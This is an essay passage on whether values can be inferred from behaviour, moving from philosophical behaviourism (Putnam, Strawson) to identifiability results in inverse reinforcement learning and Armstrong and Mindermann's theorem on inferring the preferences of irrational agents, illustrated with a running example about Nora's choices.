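Economists borrowed some of their suspicion of inner states from behaviourism, which also had defenders in philosophy. Logical behaviourists held that talk about the mind is really talk about behaviour or dispositions to behave. In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam attacked a weaker version of this view. Its defenders no longer promised to translate every statement about the mind into statements about behaviour. But as Putnam describes it, they still thought that statements about the mind entail statements about behaviour because of what words such as "pain" mean.

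Putnam imagined a community of Super-Spartans, who can suppress every involuntary sign of pain. A Super-Spartan who touches a hot stove does not cry out or jerk her hand away. According to *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)*, a set of university teaching notes, she feels as much pain as we would. She has trained herself not to show it because she thinks doing so is shameful. If asked, she may say calmly that it hurts a great deal.

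Since calm reports are behaviour too, Putnam then imagined people he called X-worlders, who don't even talk about pain and pretend not to know what the word means. *Some objections to behaviorism*, another set of teaching notes, explains that if being in pain were nothing more than behaving in certain ways, pain without the behaviour would be as impossible as a four-sided triangle. A single coherent case would therefore refute the theory, even if no such people exist.

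A critic could object that if X-worlders never give any sign of pain, nothing distinguishes them from people who feel none. According to *Brains and Behavior* (2002), an essay on a personal website, Putnam answered by supposing that scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and learn to decode them. The waves from an X-worlder with a burned hand would then reveal that she is in pain. This makes the hypothesis testable, but scientists would have learned what the waves mean from people who do talk about their pain, and would have to assume that the waves mean the same in people who never have.

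Behaviourists have a good reply to the Super-Spartans. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* argues that most behaviourists claimed only that a difference in state of mind makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain moans and groans. A Super-Spartan might take a painkiller if she were certain nobody would find out, or be more careful near the stove next time.

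The X-worlders are a harder case, but the same reply may work. They hide their pain for a reason. If they came to believe that hiding it was pointless, they would presumably start to wince and reach for the ointment, whereas people who felt no pain would not. So the two groups differ in what they *would* do, though this difference might never appear in what they actually do. An article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy makes a related point about zombies, arguing that a total pretence would be a way of life in its own right and no longer a pretence. The X-worlders avoid this objection because they have private thoughts and a motive for concealing them, but the behaviourist can appeal to those same thoughts and that motive to explain how their behaviour would differ.

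Worley's argument works only if some differences in experience would make no difference to what the agent would do in any situation. The X-worlders don't supply such a difference. We would have to imagine people whose pain would have no effect on them, whatever they came to believe and whatever happened to them. Behaviourists would deny that this was pain, so the example would persuade only people who already think pain is simply a feeling.

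The X-worlders do show how little *actual* behaviour may reveal about values. An X-worlder who sits quietly with a burned hand may be enduring agony because she values self-control. Her neighbour, who was born unable to feel pain, sits just as quietly and may not care about self-control at all. An observer could watch both for years without learning which one was making a sacrifice.

### Creatures that never act

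Strawson's Weather Watchers, rooted creatures that care about the weather, have no behaviour to suppress. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), which quotes Strawson's description, lists thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires among the things they have. A Weather Watcher may hope all morning that the clouds will clear and be delighted when they do, but it has no disposition to do anything about the clouds.

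The same post reports that Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who think a desire is a disposition to act, seem to have found the example especially troublesome. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks Strawson refutes the idea that wanting is a disposition to act. He is less convinced by Strawson's positive account of wanting, for which he finds little argument.

A behaviourist could reply that a Weather Watcher would bring about sunshine if it had limbs and a machine for moving clouds. Similarly, a paralysed man can still want a glass of water, and he would reach for it if he could move his arm. But he already has the habits and skills that would guide his arm, and the injury only stops them from working, whereas a Weather Watcher never had any. Giving it limbs and the ability to use them would mean building a different creature, whose behaviour might depend more on the builder than on what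 the Weather Watcher had wanted.

Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, identifies the general problem with this reply. If we can specify any conditions we like, anyone who desires something can count as disposed to act, because she would bring it about if she were able to and nothing else got in the way. The claim that desires are dispositions to act is then true of every possible case, so it tells us nothing. Desires that nobody could act on can seem whimsical, but Milligan thinks concern for other people can make them serious. For example, a man may desperately want his friend's late mother not to have suffered. He can't do anything about it, but it would be strange to say that he doesn't really care.

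The behaviourist might instead look for choices inside the Weather Watcher's head. Milligan notes that by "action" Strawson means overt, public behaviour. Perhaps a Weather Watcher can still choose to picture a sunny afternoon instead of listening to the rain. Someone who thinks values consist in choices could count such mental choices. But no observer could see them, so he would save his claim about what values are by giving up the claim that watching an agent reveals its values.

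One could also deny that Weather Watchers have values, on the grounds that values guide choices and a Weather Watcher that makes none cares about sunshine without quite valuing it. But this only makes choice a necessary part of valuing. A Weather Watcher that hopes for sun still cares about something different from one that hopes for rain, and the difference can't consist in their choices, since neither makes any.

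### Predicting preferences from the brain

Putnam's V-waves were science fiction, but researchers have since tried to predict people's choices from brain activity recorded while they weren't choosing anything. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) asked whether such predictions could help economists when choice data are scarce or unreliable. They related people's choices to how their brains had responded to the options when they weren't making a decision, then used that relationship to predict choices about new items and by new groups of people. They judged the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

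Feasibility is a modest standard. Guessing between two options is right half the time, so a method can reliably beat chance and still be wrong about many individual choices. A major obstacle is measurement error. Suppose Nora's brain responds slightly more strongly to tea than to coffee, and the random error in measuring this difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation twice the size of the difference. A single measurement would identify the right drink only about 69% of the time. Averaging 16 independent measurements would cut the standard deviation to a quarter and raise the figure to about 98%. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If the picture of the tea is brighter, for example, her brain may respond more strongly to it every time.

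A more basic limitation is that researchers use choices to find out what the brain responses mean. In a model trained to predict choices, a response counts as a sign of preference only if people who show it tend to choose accordingly. The model is therefore useful for predicting whether Nora would pick tea or coffee if nobody has ever offered her the choice. But when she picks tea against her better judgement, the model is correct if it predicts tea. It can't show that she values her sleep more unless researchers also compare her brain responses with what she says she values.

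The results still count against the crudest version of the claim that values are choices, which says that someone has no preference until she makes a choice that reveals it. If the brain's response to an option predicts a later choice, something relevant to that choice was already there. A more careful behaviourist can accept this and say researchers have found the physical basis of a disposition to choose, as a chemist might find what makes sugar soluble before anyone puts it in water. A scan of a Weather Watcher's brain would be harder to interpret, because the Weather Watcher has never made a choice that researchers could check the scan against. They would have to rely on a model fitted to humans and hope that a brain that had evolved without any use for action worked similarly.

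## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from a rational agent

An agent's values should be easiest to infer when it has no false beliefs, never makes a mistake and leaves a complete record of what it does in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning began with agents of roughly this kind. If an observer still can't work out what such an agent values, the cause is not irrationality or a shortage of data.

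### From a policy back to a reward

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The process also has a starting state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its total is

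r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

A rational agent follows a policy that makes the expected total as large as possible.

Suppose Nora can live in the city (A) or on the coast (B), and decides once a year whether to stay or move. She receives a reward of 1 for every year that ends on the coast and 0 for every other year, and γ is 0.9. If we assume she lives forever, moving to the coast and staying there is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Staying in the city is worth 0, so she moves to the coast and stays there.

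An observer who knows everything except R sees her do this and tries to work backwards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 and found a test for whether a reward function fits an observed policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

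(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are matrices of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, by following the policy or by taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy from then on. So the test is that in every state, the action the agent chooses leads to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to.

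Let x be Nora's reward for being in the city and y her reward for being on the coast. Since she stays on the coast once she gets there, being there is worth 10y, while being in the city is worth x + 9y. The test requires 10y to be at least x + 9y, so y must be at least x. The observer learns only this, even from watching her for a lifetime. For example, x = 0 and y = 1 pass the test, and so do x = 99 and y = 100.

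Rewards of 0 and 0 also pass. If nothing makes any difference to an agent, every policy is optimal, so zero reward fits any behaviour. An observer who assumes only that Nora is rational therefore can't rule out that she cares about nothing.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the rewards that maximise the margin by which the agent's actions beat the alternatives, minus a penalty of λ times the size of the rewards. In Nora's case the margin is y − x in both states, so an observer who limits rewards to between 0 and 1 would maximise 2(y − x) − λ(x + y). This gives 0 for the city and 1 for the coast if λ is below 2, and 0 for both if λ is above 2. The observer has to choose λ, because Nora's behaviour doesn't determine it.

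### Learning from occasional lapses

Real people don't always take the best option, and their lapses are informative about their reward. Brian Ziebart's maximum-entropy approach models an agent that maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is what the agent can expect from that action onwards, including the bonus for unpredictability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests one reason to think people behave a little like this. Someone with limited time to plan may take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because a mistake on the direct route matters less.

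To recover the reward, the observer guesses it, computes the policy that guess would produce, and compares how often that policy and the agent take each action in each state. The observer then adjusts the guess to reduce the differences, and repeats this until the frequencies match.

Suppose tea is worth 1 more to Nora than water and α is 1. In a one-off choice, she will take tea about 73% of the time. With zero reward she would take it half the time, so the observer can now rule out that she doesn't care. He can also tell roughly how much she cares, which he couldn't if she always chose tea. But he has to know α, since a difference of 2 with an α of 2 would also give 73%. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is wrong only about α will still rank all policies correctly. They give no such guarantee for other mistakes about how the agent chooses.

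### Arriving and staying

A different ambiguity remains even if the observer knows α. Give each state s any number Φ(s), which researchers call its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. For Nora, let the potential of the city be 0 and that of the coast 10.

| What Nora does in the year | R | Added by shaping | R′ |
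|---|---|---|---|
| stays in the city | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| moves to the coast | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| stays on the coast | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| moves back to the city | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

With either reward function, Nora moves to the coast and stays there. Under both, this is worth 10, while moving back and forth every year is worth about 5.3. The added terms cancel over time because shaping subtracts at the start of each year what it added for the state she ended the previous year in. Only the potential of her starting state remains, and she can't change that. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition function.

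But R and R′ seem to describe different people. Under R, Nora gets something from every year by the sea. Under R′, she gets a great deal from arriving and nothing afterwards, and she stays only because leaving would be so bad. We would normally say Nora values living on the coast for its own sake if R describes her, but we might hesitate to say so if R′ does.

R and R′ lead to different choices if Nora's patience changes, so they can't quite be two notations for a single set of values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. Suppose both functions also assign −5 to the move to the coast. With γ at 0.9, the move is still worth making on both, since 10 − 5 = 5. If γ falls to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, all her future years on the coast are worth only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 under R, so she stays in the city. Under R′, she still gets 10 as soon as she arrives, so she moves.

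This helps the behaviourist, because the two Noras do the same things but would act differently if they were less patient. The behaviour thesis is then true of what an observer can see while Nora's patience stays the same. But Worley's argument needs a difference in values that would make no difference to behaviour in any situation, and shaping doesn't provide one.

Doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, however patient the agent is. If the agent sometimes lapses, doubling α as well leaves its behaviour unchanged. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish Nora from someone who felt everything twice as strongly and was correspondingly more erratic. But that person would care about the same things in the same proportions, so her values would probably be the same as Nora's. The difference in intensity would matter mainly to someone weighing her interests against Nora's.

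### Watching the same agent elsewhere

Some of the ambiguity disappears if the observer can change the agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and go through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent's route shows that it does care about y. In another, it goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare.

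They then imagine an experimenter who can set the transition function freely. He first offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once, and discards the losers until he has found the best state and the worst. He then measures every other state against gambles between those two, as gambles on water fixed the utility of Nora's tea. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so for the same precision per state, a world with a million states needs about twice as many experiments as one with a thousand.

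Few experimenters have that much control over anyone's world, so the researchers also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Repeated experiments are meant to reduce errors like this.

Even the all-powerful experimenter can't fully determine an agent's rewards. As with utilities, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, which Amin and Singh reasonably treat as no more important than whether to count in dollars or cents. More surprisingly, no experiment can rule out that the rewards are all zero, since an agent that cares about nothing might happen to act like one that cares about something. Amin and Singh therefore require the method to work only on agents that care about something.

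Their success also rests on the assumption that reward depends only on the agent's current state. R meets this condition, because every year that ends on the coast is worth 1. R′ doesn't, because a year that ends on the coast is worth 10 if Nora has just arrived and 0 if she was already there. So the experimenter rules out R′ by assuming in advance that Nora doesn't care about arrivals, not by watching her. That is a substantial assumption to make about people, since many of us care about arriving, winning or finishing and then lose interest.

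### Using the reward somewhere new

Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and ask which reward functions an observer with unlimited data can't tell apart. If the agent maximises reward plus entropy, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, or by both. The same holds in a closely related model, the Boltzmann-rational agent, which is more likely to choose better actions.

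Two reward functions can differ on something people care about and still produce the same behaviour, because they divide the same average reward differently between outcomes. Suppose Nora's bus is late half the time. A punctual journey might be worth 4 to her and a late one 0, or both might be worth 2 because she doesn't mind being late. The bus is worth 2 on average in either case, so if walking is worth 1, she takes the bus every day. An observer could record ten thousand of her journeys without learning whether she cares about punctuality.

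If he only wants to predict or imitate her on this route, he doesn't need to know. Skalse and Abate show that when the environment and the discount factor stay the same, all the rewards that fit an agent of either kind rank every possible policy in the same order. Strictly optimal agents reveal less. If Nora always takes tea when she could have tea, coffee or water, we can't tell from her choices whether she prefers coffee to water.

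This ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment. If roadworks make the bus late nine times in ten, the bus is worth 0.4 to the Nora who cares about punctuality, so she walks. It is still worth 2 to the Nora who doesn't. Skalse and Abate prove that a method that leaves this ambiguity can't guarantee even the right optimal policies after a change in the transition function, however small. Their measure of the difference between rewards runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1. Some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are nearly 1 apart in the new environment. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, such as when Nora becomes less patient.

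A tiny change matters so much because the observer hasn't excluded extreme rewards. Suppose a punctual bus were worth 1,000,002 to Nora and a late one −999,998. The average is still 2 when the bus is late half the time, but it rises to 20,002 if the bus is punctual 51% of the time. We would reject these rewards because of what we already know about people and buses, not because Nora's behaviour rules them out. The theorems are therefore strong evidence that inferring rewards from behaviour requires other assumptions, and weaker evidence that observers who make sensible assumptions will go badly wrong.

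### When patience isn't constant

With a discount factor, each year's delay reduces the worth of a reward by the same proportion. This is exponential discounting. A good deal of research suggests that people discount more nearly hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30, while going home is worth 0. If k is 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth

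−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it looks better than going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

They distinguish three ways of handling this conflict. A resolute person joins and exercises, as originally planned. A naïve person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and doesn't join. She behaves the same as someone who has no interest in being fit, though she would get as much from the results as the resolute person. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes a person's preferences reverse merely because time has passed, so these differences disappear under it.

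Skalse and Abate then study versions of these three people who sometimes lapse, in environments where every sequence of choices must eventually end. In nearly all such environments, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the person's discounting over the first step matches the exponential rate. Someone who wants to help Nora act on stable preferences would need her reward function to work out what she would do if her preferences didn't reverse, but her actual behaviour doesn't single out the right one.

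### Weighing values someone has already named

An observer can make the problem easier by considering fewer reward functions. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values, such as comfort and efficiency. They first learn a reward function for each value from comparisons that grade how much better one course of action serves that value than another. They then use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the weight each agent gives each value. The method assumes that everyone understands the values in the same way, that agents choose rationally, and that an agent's overall reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each value.

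They tested it on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The three values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the simulation measured by fuel use, a comfort cost and travel time. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' behaviour without error, but some of the weights were wrong. The last column shows how often the learned weights gave the right preference between randomly selected routes.

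| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The method gave sustainability a weight of almost 15% for the driver in the second row, who doesn't care about it at all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads also tend to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who worries about emissions often take the same route. More data wouldn't have helped, because the method already had the drivers' complete policies instead of a sample of trips. An experimenter might do better by adding roads that are fast but use a lot of fuel, much as Amin and Singh moved the walls of their maze.

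Another simulation modelled firefighters who balance professional caution against saving people at all costs, and the method recovered the weights to within about 0.002. This accuracy may be due to the lack of a strong correlation between the values. It may also be due to the some randomness in the firefighters' choices, because occasional lapses show how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, whereas the simulated drivers always took the best route. Neither simulation tests whether real people weigh values in this way.

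*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to groups by clustering agents, again in simulated environments. If two groups of drivers take the same routes for different reasons, a method that relies only on their routes could easily put them in one cluster.

### The argument for a bottleneck

An observer who could determine the weights in principle might still need an impossible number of observations. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post that quotes Worley's statement about simple structure, argues that human values are learnable only because they have few dimensions. It suggests that evolution routed motivation through a few channels so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a good sign, because we would expect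 it if a lot of information had been compressed into a little.

The calculation behind the argument comes from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. They considered an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as fuel use and travel time. A learner watches m demonstrations, estimates how much of each feature the agent obtains on average, and looks for a policy that obtains about the same. To do almost as well as the agent, within an error of ε and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

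m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, this gives the following numbers of demonstrations.

| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

Going from 1,000 features to 10 cuts the number by a factor of about 177. The post concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless, though its author is confident only in the direction of the argument, not the numbers.

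The main problem is that the bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be far more than necessary. If an agent starts in the same place every day, in a world without chance, and always does the same thing, a single demonstration would show everything it ever does. The bound for ten features and a γ of 0.99 would still be 120 million demonstrations. Showing that complex values are unlearnable would require a lower bound, a proof that no method could succeed with fewer demonstrations. The post suggests a better test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off.

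The bound also takes the features as given. A commenter on the post points out that something with few dimensions can still need a long description. A language model may represent elephants with a single direction in its internal activity, but sending an alien one number wouldn't explain elephants to it, because the number is useful only to a mind that already knows what an elephant is. "Fairness" might likewise be one of ten features of human values and still take volumes to define. Abbeel and Ng's formula doesn't count the data needed to learn that definition. The post's author accepts that each dimension could have a long description, "but not arbitrarily high".

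The same commenter also doubts that a genetic bottleneck would keep values simple. Even if the brain's built-in rewards are fairly simple, what a person comes to value also depends on a lifetime of complex experience. The commenter adds that any effective learner, including the brain, needs a bias towards simplicity, so genes may not be responsible for any simplicity that values have.

A small number of dimensions also doesn't guarantee that behaviour will reveal the weights. The simulated drivers had only three values, and the observer knew what they were and had the drivers' complete policies, but still inferred that one driver cared about the environment when that driver didn't. A bottleneck may still help with identifiability, as the post claims, because there are fewer weights to confuse.

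## Inferring the values of an irrational agent

Nora has decided to give up caffeine to sleep better, but at four o'clock she makes tea. An observer who assumes she is rational will conclude that she values tea more than sleep. Her friends would say that she values her sleep and has a weakness for tea. To decide between these explanations, the observer has to infer both what she values and how well she pursues it from her behaviour alone.

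Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough. They assume that the observer knows the environment and Nora's whole policy π, so he can predict what she would do in any state and would learn nothing more by watching her. He wants to find the planner p and the reward function R that produced the policy, but he can check only whether a pair is compatible with it, meaning that p(R) = π.

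### Four explanations of a cup of tea

Suppose Nora's only choice is between tea and water at four o'clock, and she always takes tea. At least four combinations of values and decision procedure are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for water | Why she takes tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 1 is higher than 0 |
| takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | −1 is lower than 0 |
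| takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | the rewards make no difference |
| takes the highest reward unless she has a craving | 0 | 1 | she has a craving at four |

The perfect minimiser fits the observed behaviour only because its rewards are reversed too. If tea were worth 1 to it and water 0, it would take water. The two reversals cancel out in every environment, so an experimenter who moved the walls of a maze to learn more about an agent, like Amin and Singh's, could never tell this minimiser from the maximiser. Reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but reversing the rewards turns the best policy into the worst.

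The table lists two zeros as the rewards for the planner that ignores rewards, but any other numbers would lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Nora's tea-drinking is therefore compatible with her loving water, or with her caring about nothing.

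The problem remains when the observer reasons in probabilities. Suppose he considers only the maximiser and the minimiser, and initially thinks Nora is equally likely to prefer tea or water. If he is 99% sure that she is a maximiser, seeing her take tea makes him 99% sure that she prefers it. If he thinks the two planners are equally likely, he stays at 50%. A thousand more cups won't change either figure, because both explanations predict every cup. All his confidence comes from what he assumed about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

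This ignorance matters when someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose a machine has to choose Nora's drink and knows only that each reward is between −1 and 1. Its regret is the difference between the total reward that the best policy would get and the total that its own policy gets:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R).

If the machine brings tea when tea is worth −1 and water 1, its regret is 2, the highest possible. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret is at most 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no policy can guarantee less than half of the maximum regret, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply that theorem to this problem.

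The theorem can be proved using the reward function with the largest gap, D, between its best and worst policies. Whatever the machine does, its regret under that reward function and its regret under the reversed one add up to D, so one of them must be at least D/2. This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that Nora is at all likely to hate tea.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

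Any set of data fits infinitely many hypotheses, and scientists cope partly by preferring simple ones. One might hope that the minimiser and the planner that ignores rewards are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

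1. A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can also turn the policy into certain silly pairs. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both parts of that pair gives one more.
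3. These silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Can Eren Sezener's method looks for the simplest combination of two programs, one for the agent and one for its reward function, that explains what the agent does. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, this search could easily find one of the silly pairs. Simplicity also can't settle whether a person wants something or its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs, so for any sensible account of Nora there is another about as simple, in which she wants the opposite and is hopeless at getting it.

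Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to a single symbol. The proof assumes a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't help either. It would exclude the three silly pairs, but not a pair that uses one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

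Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the silly ones. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of her biases in every situation. In one experiment, for instance, anchoring on an irrelevant number seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence condition, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of Nora's biases would therefore contain information about whoever was judging her, and that information isn't in her policy.

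The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, simplicity would not single out the sensible pair. Suppose Nora's brain applies a planner to a reward function, and the shortest program for her policy does the same. The sensible pair would then be only about as simple as the silly ones. A better reason for caution is that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the argument, makes this point. He considers the proof only suggestive about the techniques that machine learning researchers use to favour simple models.

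One reader of Armstrong's post objected that a few obvious constraints would exclude the silly pairs. For example, when a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, we can surely reject any account on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but replied that a huge number of wrong ones would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Neither showed how many constraints would be enough. The reader was right that nobody starts from complete ignorance, but we reject the stabbing account because of what we already believe about people, which is the kind of assumption the theorem requires.

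### Zombies, robots and poker players

The proof uses only states, actions, rewards and planners, so it applies equally to Nora, her zombie twin and a chess program. It therefore supports a version of the behaviour thesis without relying on the consciousness thesis. Worley accepts a similar point in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, where he writes that inferring preferences from observation requires normative assumptions. That conclusion does not depend on his claims about consciousness.

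Some of the pairs might differ only in notation. A chess program that picks the move with the highest score plays exactly like one that reverses the scores and picks the lowest, and we would say that both are trying to win. This seems to be only a difference in notation as long as the scores stay with the program that uses them. But if someone copies the reversed scores into a helper that picks the highest, the helper will try to lose. Nora's case involves more than notation, because a contented tea-drinker and a woman who gives in to a craving are different people.

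The theorem gives less support to Worley's further claim that part of an agent's values always stays hidden inside it. Armstrong sums up his view as "Humans have no values… nor do any agent", unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. If he is right, there may be no hidden values to find.

He imagines a simple agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another button until somebody flips the switch again. Perhaps the agent likes the first button, and the switch overrides its will as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it likes the second button, and the switch frees it from some constraint. Or the switch may change which button it likes. We can't tell which description is right, even though we know the agent's entire program. We might say that none of them is right for an agent this simple, but few of us would say that about Nora.

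Looking inside an agent can help in other cases. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and must decide whether to call or fold. Her cards suggest she will probably win if she calls, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have an even better hand. She calls. She may be trying to win money, relying on her cards, or trying to flatter Bob by losing to him, relying on his confidence. If we found that she decided by calculating her chances from the cards and following a rule to call when she was likely to win, we could conclude that she wanted the money.

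But we would first need to know which part of her brain represents cards and which represents Bob. Evidence from inside an agent therefore needs interpretation too. In Alice's case, it is also evidence about how she reached her decision, and we could use it the same way if she were a zombie.

### Assumptions that add information

People judge each other to be irrational all the time, and often agree in these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions that don't come from observation and go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

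Armstrong has suggested starting with regret. If Nora lies awake wishing she had drunk water, an observer who assumes that regret is evidence about her reward function can reject the account in which she is happy to have drunk tea. Without that assumption, her groaning is just another action that a planner could produce. Turchin and Denkenberger object that someone might regret every choice, which would make regret uninformative. A more common problem is that people regret bad luck as well as bad decisions. A man who sensibly insures his house may regret paying the premiums when it doesn't burn down.

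Armstrong has also proposed inferring a person's values from all the statements about values they might agree to, and how strongly they would agree. This assumes that what people agree to is good evidence of what they value. Yet he and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots suggest using facial expressions, body language or questionnaires to measure what people like, choices to measure what they want, and stated preferences to measure what they approve of. This would show that Nora wants tea without approving of it, but someone would still have to decide which of these attitudes expresses her values.

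*New year, new research agenda post* proposes taking into account people's preferences about how they are modelled. Nora might want others to treat her tea-drinking as a weakness, which would be a good reason to do so. But an observer has to identify that preference before respecting it, and the theorem applies to that preference too.

The most common assumption is that people are nearly rational and make mistakes only at random. This works badly when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose Nora would be better off with water but gives in to her craving for tea on nine afternoons out of ten. An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model with α at 1 will conclude that tea is worth about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) more to her than water. If he watches her for another year and the pattern continues, he will become more confident in this wrong conclusion.

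Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with this by modelling specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and inferring them along with the person's preferences. Their method requires researchers to know in advance what kinds of bias to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a more basic doubt about whether rationality consists in satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. If it doesn't, an observer who uses that standard may count some reasonable choices as mistakes.

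### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could train a system to discover biases instead of listing them themselves. Rohin Shah and colleagues pursued this idea in *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising first try in a later version of their paper. The system's model of the planner has many adjustable parameters. The model starts out noisily rational and then changes to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases.

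According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the approach depends on two assumptions. One is that the agent's planner is close to noisily rational. In Nora's case, the search would begin near the perfect maximiser, so it would probably never reach the perfect minimiser, even though the minimiser fits her behaviour equally well.

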